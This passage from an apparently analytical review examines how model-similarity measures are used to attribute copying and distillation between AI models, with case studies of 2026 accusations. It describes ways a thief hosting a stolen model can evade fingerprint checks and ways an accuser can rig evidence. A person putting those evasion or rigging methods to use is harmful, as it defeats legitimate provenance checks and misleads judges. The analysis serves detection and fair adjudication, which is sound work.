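Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested the reference-based score under those conditions. Their suspects were 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two of R1's students. They also tested their own method, SCOUT, which uses the other candidate teachers as its baseline and needs only text. Each entry is the number of models, out of 12, for which the method picked R1 from ten candidates:

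| Prompts | Reference from before distillation | Reference from after distillation | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct, mathematics | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| s1, mathematics | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| OASST1, conversation | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Dolly, conversation | 4 | 2 | 12 |

If the reference model was taken from after the distillation, both models have already learned from R1, so subtracting one's results from the other's removes most of the evidence. The failure on conversation is more surprising because the reference was correct. The original models specialised in mathematics, so perhaps almost any further training improved their predictions of ordinary conversation, whatever its source.

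SCOUT compares grammatical patterns of three to five words. Let $\delta_i(S,T_k)$ be the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the average pattern of candidate $T_k$. Let $\mu_i(T_k)$ be the average distance of the other candidates from $T_k$ on the same prompt, and $\sigma(T_k)$ the spread of those distances. The score is

$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{N\,\sigma(T_k)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big],$$

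and the lowest score wins. Suppose a student is 0.50 from candidate A and 0.60 from B, so that A looks closer. If the other candidates are on average 0.45 from A but 0.75 from B, the student is farther from A than they are and closer to B. With a spread of 0.10 for both, the scores are 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, and SCOUT names B.

Jang and colleagues also ran their method without the correction. On both sets of conversation prompts, only the corrected distances assigned all 12 models to R1. The raw distances did well on mathematics, and on one set they needed fewer prompts than the corrected ones. The correction therefore isn't always necessary, but an examiner wouldn't know in advance when it is.

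SCOUT's result depends on the list of candidate teachers. Adding models closely related to the true teacher sharply reduced SCOUT's accuracy, since successive versions of a model produce similar text. Further training on another model's answers can also hide the original teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't show that the developer never used the teacher's outputs.

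The examiner can also train a population of models as a baseline, though this takes more compute. In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 models on a Qwen teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers from elsewhere. For each of 500 questions, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's text. They then calculated how much more likely the suspect's result would be for a distilled model than for an independent one, and added the logarithms of these ratios.

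Single questions barely separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.67. The totals over all 500 separated them completely.

Unlike the p-values in the margin test, this p-value allows for differences between independently trained models, because it ranks the suspect among the 50 independent ones. It therefore can't fall below 1 in 51, or about 0.02. To run the test, the examiner must know some of the questions the suspect trained on, for instance from the teacher's query logs, and must imitate the suspect's training procedure. Because the independent models learned from reference answers, the experiment doesn't show whether the test can distinguish this teacher's students from those of a similar teacher.

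An owner can watermark the teacher's text and later check suspected students for traces of the watermark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) test whether a suspect's text fits the owner's secret key better than it fits decoy keys that the owner never used. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they detected 79 per cent of distilled models in the easiest setting and 45 per cent in the hardest. Because the decoys provide a baseline, the owner doesn't need an earlier checkpoint or a list of rival teachers. However, the method can't detect distillation from answers that the teacher gave before it was watermarked.

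## How distance measures mislead, by accident and by design

A distance measure can make unrelated models look like copies or fail to detect a real copy. Unrelated models are sometimes close by accident, because developers who work on the same problem with similar data build similar models. People can also cause either error deliberately, since a thief can disguise a copy and an owner can choose a test that makes an independently built model look like one.

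### Models trained on similar data

Dataset inference looks for traces of the victim's training data in the suspect. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) observe that training moves a classifier's decision boundary away from its training examples. A picture from the training set therefore tends to lie farther from the boundary than a similar new picture. A surrogate learns from the victim's answers, so the victim's training pictures should also lie unusually far from the surrogate's boundary, even if the surrogate's maker never had them.

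With black-box access, the examiner estimates the distance by adding noise to a picture in a random direction, in growing steps, until the label changes. Maini and colleagues call this a Blind Walk and repeat it 30 times per picture. The owner trains a small network on the victim's distances to predict whether a picture came from the private training set or from public data. The examiner then measures distances on the suspect, scores them with this network, and uses a t-test to compare the average scores of the private and public pictures. If the p-value is small, the examiner declares the suspect stolen. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

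Maini and colleagues reported that an owner could claim theft with more than 99 per cent confidence by revealing only 50 training examples. They also tested an independent model, and their method did not flag it as stolen.

That control was too easy, as Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, because the independent model had trained on the same public pictures that the test used for comparison. Those pictures would lie far from that model's decision boundary, which probably explains its negative score gap. Szyller and colleagues instead split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained the victim on one half and an independent model on the other, and trained neither model on the public pictures.

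These are the results of both studies on CIFAR-10, with ten private pictures. A larger gap makes the suspect look more like a copy:

| Study | Suspect | Score gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | The victim itself | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ |
| Maini and colleagues | Surrogate trained on labels | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Maini and colleagues | Independent, trained on the public pictures | −0.40 | 0.68 |
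| Szyller and colleagues | The victim itself | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ |
| Szyller and colleagues | Independent, trained on the other half | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ |
| Szyller and colleagues | Independent, trained on the public pictures | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The model trained on the other half had never seen the victim's data or learned from its answers, but the test classified it as stolen. Revealing more private pictures, up to 100, made the false result stronger. Giving the scoring network more training data or more layers didn't fix the error.

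The result is odd because the innocent model was trained on neither the private nor the public pictures. If both sets came from the same distribution, a valid t-test would rarely find a difference between them. The test may therefore be detecting some other difference between the sets, which would also affect its results for real suspects.

Szyller and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For a simplified linear classifier with $m$ training examples and $D$ features of pure noise, an owner who reveals $k$ examples has a false positive rate of

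$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right).$$

With 50,000 training examples and ten noise features, the rate is 49 per cent for ten revealed examples and still 31 per cent for 10,000. But this calculation uses a fixed cut-off halfway between the gaps expected from a copy and from an innocent model. A t-test allows for the noise in a small sample, so the formula doesn't explain a p-value of $10^{-8}$.

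An owner can check for the problem by training several models on separate but similar data and comparing the suspect's gap with theirs. Surrogates may still be hard to catch this way. The innocent model's gap of 1.14 is larger than the surrogate's 1.01, although the two studies used different victims. The risk of accusing an innocent model is greatest in narrow fields, where two companies may buy data from the same vendor. Owners of medical or financial data may also be unable to reveal enough of it to run the test.

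### Separately built models that share mistakes

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which affects any test based on agreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public collections of multiple-choice answers and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Expected if wrong answers were random | Observed average |
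|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair in the Hugging Face collection and 97.5 per cent of pairs in Helm agreed more often than random wrong answers would.

Suppose an examiner finds 100 questions that both the victim and a suspect get wrong, each with three wrong options. An average pair of models in Helm would give the same wrong answer on 60 of them. If the examiner assumes that independent models pick wrong answers at random, the expected number is 33, and 60 is 5.7 standard errors higher. The p-value would look like overwhelming evidence of copying, even though the pair is typical.

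Accurate models are at greater risk of being mistaken for copies. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the Helm data. It predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

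*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using a score that corrects for accuracy. It divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

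Even near-perfect agreement can be hard to interpret. In Helm, a vision model from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and the related Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87 per cent, and their shared errors covered about 22 per cent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between these two models. The agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which model came first or whether both derive from a third.

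Tests that look for the victim's errors in a suspect, such as the simple baseline of Godinot and colleagues, are therefore only as reliable as their control models. For a language model, the controls should be about as accurate and as recent as the suspect, and should come from several developers. An examiner can also drop the questions on which the controls repeat the victim's mistakes, then test the suspect on new questions chosen by the same rule. Both studies cover models from 2025 or earlier, so their averages are outdated baselines for current models.

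### Changing the activations but not the answers

Reordering a network's units doesn't affect centred kernel alignment (CKA), but a thief can manipulate it in other ways. Tang and colleagues note that at least three fingerprints for language models, REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, rely on CKA.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that moving some of the points in one set of activations far enough in a single direction can greatly lower its CKA with another set. Moving a single point can be enough. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move, the network's answers needn't change.

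Suppose a layer has one unit, which outputs 1 for 50 inputs and −1 for another 50. A copy of the network has a second unit in that layer, which outputs 30 for one of the first 50 inputs and 0 for the other 99, and the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero. The two networks return the same answers, but the CKA between their activations in that layer is only 0.12.

In this example, the correction for small samples described earlier brings the score back to 1, because it leaves out each input's dot product with itself, which is the only dot product the new unit changes. But if the new unit outputs 30 for two of the positive inputs, the corrected score is only 0.09.

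Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA by further training. They started from a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers:

| Goal of the further training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Make the first and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| Make all layers similar | 85.5% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% |

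Researchers could arrange the layer-by-layer scores into pictures of a carrot, a sword and a Christmas tree while keeping the networks' accuracy at 85.3 per cent or higher. In the network trained to make all its layers similar, part of one class had moved far from the rest in the last hidden layer, much as the theory suggests.

These experiments compared layers within one network, not a victim with a copy, so they don't measure how easily a thief could evade REEF. But they show that a low CKA score is weak evidence of independence when someone had a reason to lower it. Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures, especially when the examiner doesn't know how a model was made. The examiner should also repeat the comparison without the few inputs that have the largest activations. If the score then rises sharply, those inputs were obscuring a similarity between the models.

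### Language-model fingerprints against a hostile host

Developers of fingerprints often test them against ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning, but a thief can design an attack against a particular method. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten black-box fingerprints against such attacks. Their attacker has the stolen weights and offers the model through a query service, so the attacker can change the answers before returning them. The attacker also knows how the fingerprinting method works, but not the owner's secret queries.

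The host of a suspected copy may be able to evade fingerprint checks in four ways. Some owners check for an exact planted answer, which the host can block. Models are often unusually confident when they give memorised answers, so the host can recognise those answers and interfere only with them. Other methods use prompts that look like gibberish, which the host can refuse. If the fingerprint is a statistical pattern in the text, the host may be able to learn the pattern from other text that the model writes.

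The attacks removed 94 to 100 per cent of the responses for nine of the ten methods, counting the best result for each. The results also depend on the model and on how strictly the owner compares answers. These are results from individual tests, mostly with lenient matching:

| Fingerprint | What the owner checks | Queries that no longer identified the model | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprints | A memorised reply to a fixed kind of prompt | 100% | Under 5% |
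| Chain&Hash | A random word in reply to an unusual question | 95% | Under 6% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | A longer, natural-looking reply | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | A short phrase written into the weights | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | An invented fact about a novel | About 95% on a Qwen model, 70% on a Llama model | Almost none |
| ProFLingo and RoFL | A response to a specially optimised prompt | 100% | Almost none |

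Nasery and colleagues measured quality as average accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the model without the attack. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, science and trivia, so they could miss damage to long answers or conversation.

A more lenient comparison makes evasion harder. If the owner accepts the planted answer anywhere in the reply, not just at the start, the host has to interfere with more of the text. But an unrelated model is then more likely to produce the answer by chance.

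A high success rate for the attacker doesn't always clear the suspect either. In the Chain&Hash test, the owner had planted 128 answers, and about six would survive if the attack stopped 95 per cent of them. If an innocent model has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, the chance of six or more matches is less than one in 100 million. The host escapes detection only if the owner requires more than six matches.

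The method that held up best was a watermark that appears in answers on chosen subjects such as medicine, but an attack evaded it on 65 per cent of queries. The attack exploited the watermark's appearance outside those subjects. The owner had trained the model to limit the watermark to them, but about 35 per cent of texts generated from other prompts also showed signs of it.

*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports better results for a related approach. In their own evaluation, the developers detected its fingerprint in every targeted test on three models from the Llama and Qwen families. The tests included fine-tuning, changed system prompts, paraphrased outputs and attempts to set the beginning of an answer. Two earlier fingerprints often failed the same tests, and further training on one dataset reduced their success rates to between zero and 40 per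 cent. Independent testers should also try to learn the watermark's pattern, as Nasery and colleagues did when they attacked the subject-based watermark.

Nasery and colleagues did not test methods that read a model's weights or activations. The few adaptive tests of such methods in 2026 had mixed results. As described earlier, the gate fingerprint failed with little loss in the model's quality, but TrFP, the method of Tang and colleagues, still worked on the owner's private inputs.

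### What secret inputs can and can't protect

In the tests of both TrFP and DeepJudge, secret inputs exposed copies even after a thief had trained the copy to behave differently on the inputs the thief knew. An owner who keeps sets of secret inputs in reserve should generate them all by the same procedure, so that a new set has the same error rate as the old one.

Keeping test inputs secret doesn't help if the attacker hosting the copy can recognise their type, so they must also be hard to distinguish from normal use. Nasery and colleagues never gave their attacker the secret queries, but the attacker could still refuse every gibberish prompt or block every suspiciously confident answer, with little effect on ordinary users.

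The thief may also change the model's behaviour on all inputs. Szyller and colleagues showed this with adversarial training, which makes labels more stable during a Blind Walk. They gave the thief the victim's whole training set, which should make the theft easy for dataset inference to detect. After adversarial training, the p-values were 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the test no longer found theft. Accuracy fell from 92 to 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-100. Running the test with up to four times as many noise steps didn't restore detection.

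Each test also uses up some of the secret inputs, because the suspect's operator can record them. A query that once looked like ordinary traffic may stand out when the owner repeats it from another account. If the owner has to publish the inputs as evidence in court, other thieves can train their copies to respond differently to them.

### How an accuser can manufacture closeness

An owner who has already seen a suspect's answers can make almost any model look like a copy. Suppose a victim, an innocent suspect and three controls each answer 10,000 questions. The victim and the suspect give the same wrong answer to 600 of them. For 100 of those questions, none of the controls gives that answer. If the owner presents only those 100 questions as the test, the suspect matches the victim every time and the controls never do. On new questions, the suspect might match the victim no more often than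 the controls do.

An accuser can choose the metric and the controls in the same way, for example by comparing a very accurate suspect with weak controls. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that an accurate pair of models agrees on shared errors about 14 percentage points more often than an average pair, even without copying.

An honest owner who tries several measures and reports only the most striking one makes the same mistake. Readers can't see this selection unless the owner also discloses the failed attempts.

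### False claims prepared in advance

Making the owner choose the inputs before seeing the suspect prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't prevent every false claim. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a dishonest accuser who prepares the evidence before the suspect model exists. They reviewed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting methods and described a common procedure in which the accuser registers a set of inputs and expected answers. A judge accepts the claim if:

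- the accuser's own model gives enough of the registered answers
- the suspect gives enough of them too
- the evidence matches what the accuser registered
- the registration is older than any that the suspect's owner has made.

The accuser registers evidence without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the model, the inputs and the answers. The judge can later use the code to check that nobody changed them, and a trusted timestamp shows when the accuser made it. Liu and colleagues added a timestamp to all the methods they reviewed to make cheating harder, although most of the original descriptions didn't include one.

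The accuser rigs the registered inputs as described earlier, using adversarial examples that fool their own model. These examples often also fool a model that a rival later trains independently on similar data. The accuser therefore needs data similar to the rival's but no access to the rival's model.

Liu and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in realistic settings against all five methods they tested: Adi and colleagues' trigger set, the entangled watermark, DAWN, a fingerprint made from adversarial examples, and dataset inference. The targets included models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

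The judge can set the decision threshold at the highest score of several independent models, which catches most copies but makes false claims easy. Setting it at the lowest score of several known surrogates makes false claims difficult but lets a thief escape by weakening the evidence only slightly. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups the most sensible choice in practice, though it makes false claims easier than the surrogate-based threshold does.

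In their procedure, the judge sets a single threshold before receiving any claims, using inputs it prepared honestly. The judge therefore never tests its independent models on the accuser's rigged inputs. These models score low on honest inputs but may score high on rigged ones.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. After its false-claim attack, independent models were on average about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. It proposes targeted fingerprints, which fix a particular answer in advance. This should help, since Liu and colleagues note that making different models give the same chosen wrong answer is harder than making them err in any way. But their attack also succeeded against methods that require specific answers.

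### Committing to the whole test

A timestamp proves when the accuser chose the evidence, but not that they chose it honestly. A trusted third party can check both if it controls the test as well as the date. The accuser would register the model, the method for generating inputs, the distance measure, the rules for choosing controls and the threshold. The third party would then generate the inputs by the registered method, using random numbers that the accuser can't choose.

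Some methods don't allow this, because the owner must plant the answers during training. For those, the third party should run the accuser's inputs on independent models that the accuser didn't select. These should include models trained on data similar to the suspect's, since rigged inputs may transfer only to such models. If the independent models also give the registered answers, the suspect's matching answers are not evidence of copying.

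The third party also has to count registrations. Otherwise an accuser could register hundreds of input sets and reveal only the one that happens to match a rival's model. A useful record would show how many claims each owner registered for a model and how many tests they ran.

This arrangement requires a third party with enough data and computing power to train suitable controls, and the owner has to trust it with secret inputs that would become useless if leaked. Fixed rules also limit an honest owner who later encounters an unexpected disguise. The owner can still try a new method, but should treat the first result as exploratory and confirm it on inputs that weren't used to choose the method.

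### Signs of error and how to check them

An examiner can look for the following signs before relying on a distance:

| What the examiner sees | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect shares many of the victim's errors, and both are very accurate | Accurate models make similar mistakes | Measure recent, equally accurate models from other developers on the same questions. |
| Dataset inference gives a tiny p-value | The suspect's maker used similar data | Run the whole test on models trained on separate data from the same source. |
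| The weights or activations look unrelated, but the outputs are almost identical | Someone rearranged the weights or shifted a few activations, or the suspect is a surrogate | Line up the units, leave out extreme inputs and try another measure. |
| The suspect behaves like the victim but refuses or garbles the fingerprint queries | The host is filtering prompts or answers | Use natural-looking queries and a different kind of fingerprint, or seek access to the weights. |
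| The suspect looks independent on old test inputs but close on new ones | The thief trained the copy against the old inputs | Repeat the test on another reserved set and on the controls. |
| The suspect matches perfectly on the accuser's inputs but not on new ones | The accuser selected or rigged the inputs, or the thief changed the copy's other behaviour | Run the accuser's inputs on independent models chosen by someone else. |

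## Using a distance in an accusation of theft

Even a distance that passes these checks shows only that two models are more alike than independent models usually are. Someone who accuses a developer of theft needs other evidence to show that the developer did the copying, had no permission and, in many cases, copied in a particular way.

### What a small distance leaves open

A true distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. A third model can narrow the possibilities. Suppose an examiner has lined up the units of models A, B and C, and each round of further training moved the weights almost perpendicular to the others. If two developers separately fine-tuned C, moving it by 3 to make A and by 4 to make B, then A and B are about $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ apart. If one developer instead moved C by 3 to make A, and another moved A by 4 to make B, then C and B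 are about 5 apart. In both cases, the third model lies between the two most distant models in the lineage.

That still doesn't show which model was derived from which. If C is in the middle, A and B may both descend from C, or C may descend from A and B from C, or C may descend from B and A from C. All three histories give the same distances. If the common ancestor is a private model, the examiner can't make the comparison.

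| Open question | Evidence that could answer it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which model came first? | Release dates, or a checkpoint that the developer deposited with a third party | A developer may release a model long after finishing it. |
| Do both descend from a third model? | Both developers' training records, and comparisons with older models | The ancestor may be private. |
| Did the developer have permission? | Licences, terms of service and private contracts | A contract may be secret, or its terms unclear. |
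| How did the developer make the copy? | The suspect's training records and the victim's query logs | The developer may have bought the victim's answers from someone else. |

Training records are probably the best defence for an innocent developer. They include checkpoints saved soon after the random start, logs of the training error, and the order of the data. An examiner can repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. A developer who started from someone else's weights would have to forge the early records.

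Whether a trace of another model is evidence of theft can depend on whether that model's developer permitted copying. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, points out that DeepSeek expressly allows others to distil R1. Proving that a student model learned from R1 therefore does not show wrongdoing.

### Miqu and Llama3-V

The leaked Mistral model, Miqu-70B, would closely match both Mistral's original and Meta's Llama 2 70B, so a weight comparison could detect both copies but not show which was permitted. Zhu and colleagues' test linked Miqu to Llama 2 70B, but the explanation came from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, who said that his company had trained the model from Llama 2. Llama 2's licence lets others build on it under certain conditions, so Mistral could use Meta's weights, but whoever uploaded Miqu had no right to publish Mistral's.

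In the Llama3-V dispute of 2024, similar weights could have been misleading. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 were both supposed to contain Meta's Llama 3, so their language parts would be similar even if neither team had copied the other. MiniCPM's developers had better evidence of copying. Llama3-V's code closely resembled theirs, with some names changed, and Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips held by Tsinghua University. MiniCPM had learned to read these characters from unpublished images that its developers had scanned and labelled themselves.

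The bamboo slips also showed the direction of copying, because only one team had the pictures. A common ancestor could explain the shared ability only if it had been trained on the same private data. The accusation also depended on the licence, which allowed reuse but required attribution.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The accusation against Huawei in July 2025 relied much more on a measurement. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), published under the name HonestAGI, claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token (Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE*, 2025). Huawei allegedly used upcycling, in which a developer converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trains it further.

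Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices. This gives four lists per model, with one number for each layer. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' lists, stretching the shorter list if the models differed in depth:

| Attention matrix | Correlation, Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
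| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| *Average* | *0.927* |

Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also checked the method on models with known parents. NVIDIA had made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' curves were almost identical. Alibaba's own upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, remained similar to the model it came from.

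Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model. The Decoder reports that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and that the HonestAGI analysis had disappeared from GitHub.

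The accusers' other evidence was a 2024 copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, which Zhang (2025) reports was in Huawei's released code. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei replied that it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but it adds little to the claim about weights, because a developer can train new weights with another company's code.

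The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Weights in a large matrix usually average about zero, so their standard deviation is roughly the matrix's Frobenius norm divided by a constant. The fingerprint is therefore nearly the same as Trace and has the same weakness, since models trained with similar recipes may resemble each other without sharing any weights.

Smooth trends also produce high correlations easily. If the values rise through the layers as 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 1, 2, 4, 5 in another, the correlation is 0.99. Yoon and colleagues used p-values to judge significance, but the usual p-value for a correlation is calculated as if every layer were an independent observation. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

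The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice of controls. Typical pairs range from 0.3 to 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. If those models were trained separately, the margin between the accused pair and the closest innocent pair is only about 0.03. Yoon and colleagues identify a descendant by a "high" correlation across several matrix types, but they give no numerical threshold, so an examiner can't attach a false positive rate to their rule.

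They also cite Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, because Huawei reports using 13 trillion tokens. This reasoning is circular, because Pangu can only prove that if it was derived from the other model, which is what the fingerprint is supposed to establish.

None of this shows that Huawei trained the model independently. The resemblance appeared in all four attention matrices and, according to Yoon and colleagues, in the feed-forward layers. This pattern is a good reason to run a more specific test, which anyone can do because Huawei has released the weights. Where the matrices have compatible shapes, an examiner could match individual units, as Zhu and colleagues did, or compare the embeddings of tokens in both vocabularies. Huawei could help by releasing early checkpoints.

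Even if a match were proven, Huawei may have had the right to use the weights. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and redistribute it if they keep the required notices. The dispute would then be about attribution and Huawei's statement that it had trained the model from scratch.

### Accusations based on accounts and traffic

The best-documented distillation accusations of 2026 rest on evidence of access to the victim, not on a measured resemblance. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adds larger campaigns and more companies:

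| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

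In February, Anthropic named the companies based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The "behavioral fingerprinting" Anthropic mentions describes patterns in customers' requests, not similarities between models.

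The September report also relies on accounts, proxy networks and the content of requests. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and describes how Alibaba converted the answers into training data. Anthropic doesn't compare any of those models with Claude. It argues that the campaigns mattered by citing its own research, in which distillation greatly improved a model with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected.

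In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, naming six companies. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the capabilities that each company allegedly extracted, but they don't measure how similar the resulting models are to the American ones. To detect distillation, they advise looking for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

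OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that accusation briefly and mentions no comparison of models.

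### What traffic can prove, and what it can't

Query logs are better evidence than output distances of how the accused company could have obtained the victim's answers. They can also reveal an operation before the new model exists. But the accuser holds the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a US think tank that is itself concerned about the practice, describes the provider's exchange counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

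Attribution is also difficult when several companies use the same proxy network. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. It also reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. If a company bought transcripts, the victim's logs would show ordinary users or a reseller, not the company that trained on the answers.

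A large number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them, because the company may have discarded many answers or used them only to test its own model. If an earlier version of the suspect is available, the reference-based score of Rawat and colleagues could test whether later training brought the suspect closer to the alleged teacher. They have used it on DeepSeek-R1, and o1 ranked near the top. Logs and a positive score together would be much stronger evidence than either alone, because an innocent resemblance wouldn't explain the logs, and unused queries wouldn't explain the change in the model.

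Anyone making that comparison would have to check which model they were testing. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in one ten-day period, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for some users of coding tools. An examiner who queried such a service might compare Claude with itself and find a distance near zero. That would be evidence of forwarding, but not of distillation. If the suspect's weights are public, the examiner should run the model on their own computer.

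### Conflicting dates

NSA, CISA and FBI write in their advisory that DeepSeek extracted data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they give no version numbers.

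They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models, and the one attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The government may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Comparing outputs might not show which Claude model was the source, because successive versions of a model produce similar text.

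*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, used release dates to argue against the accusation. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, so the gap may have been about five weeks. A gap that short makes it implausible that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some of them in the last stage of training.

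### Replies from the accused and from sceptics

林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek did not respond to an enquiry sent outside office hours. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) reports that Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry called the broader accusations groundless and attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and to openness and cooperation. The commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. In these replies, neither ministry addressed the accounts or the traffic.

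Sceptics outside the Chinese government objected to the lack of evidence and to the word "theft". Shen reports that in July, before Anthropic's second report and the advisory, several AI experts called the US claims about Kimi K3 "political" and "reckless". They also argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended distillation as a way of learning but said companies should answer for breaches of privacy or contract.

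The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that his company also uses distillation to improve its models. SCSP calls authorisation the key distinction. It also warns that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese benchmark scores can't be used to tell gains from distillation apart from those due to good engineering. If the dispute is about authorisation, measuring the distance between the models can't settle it.

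### Which legal questions a distance bears on

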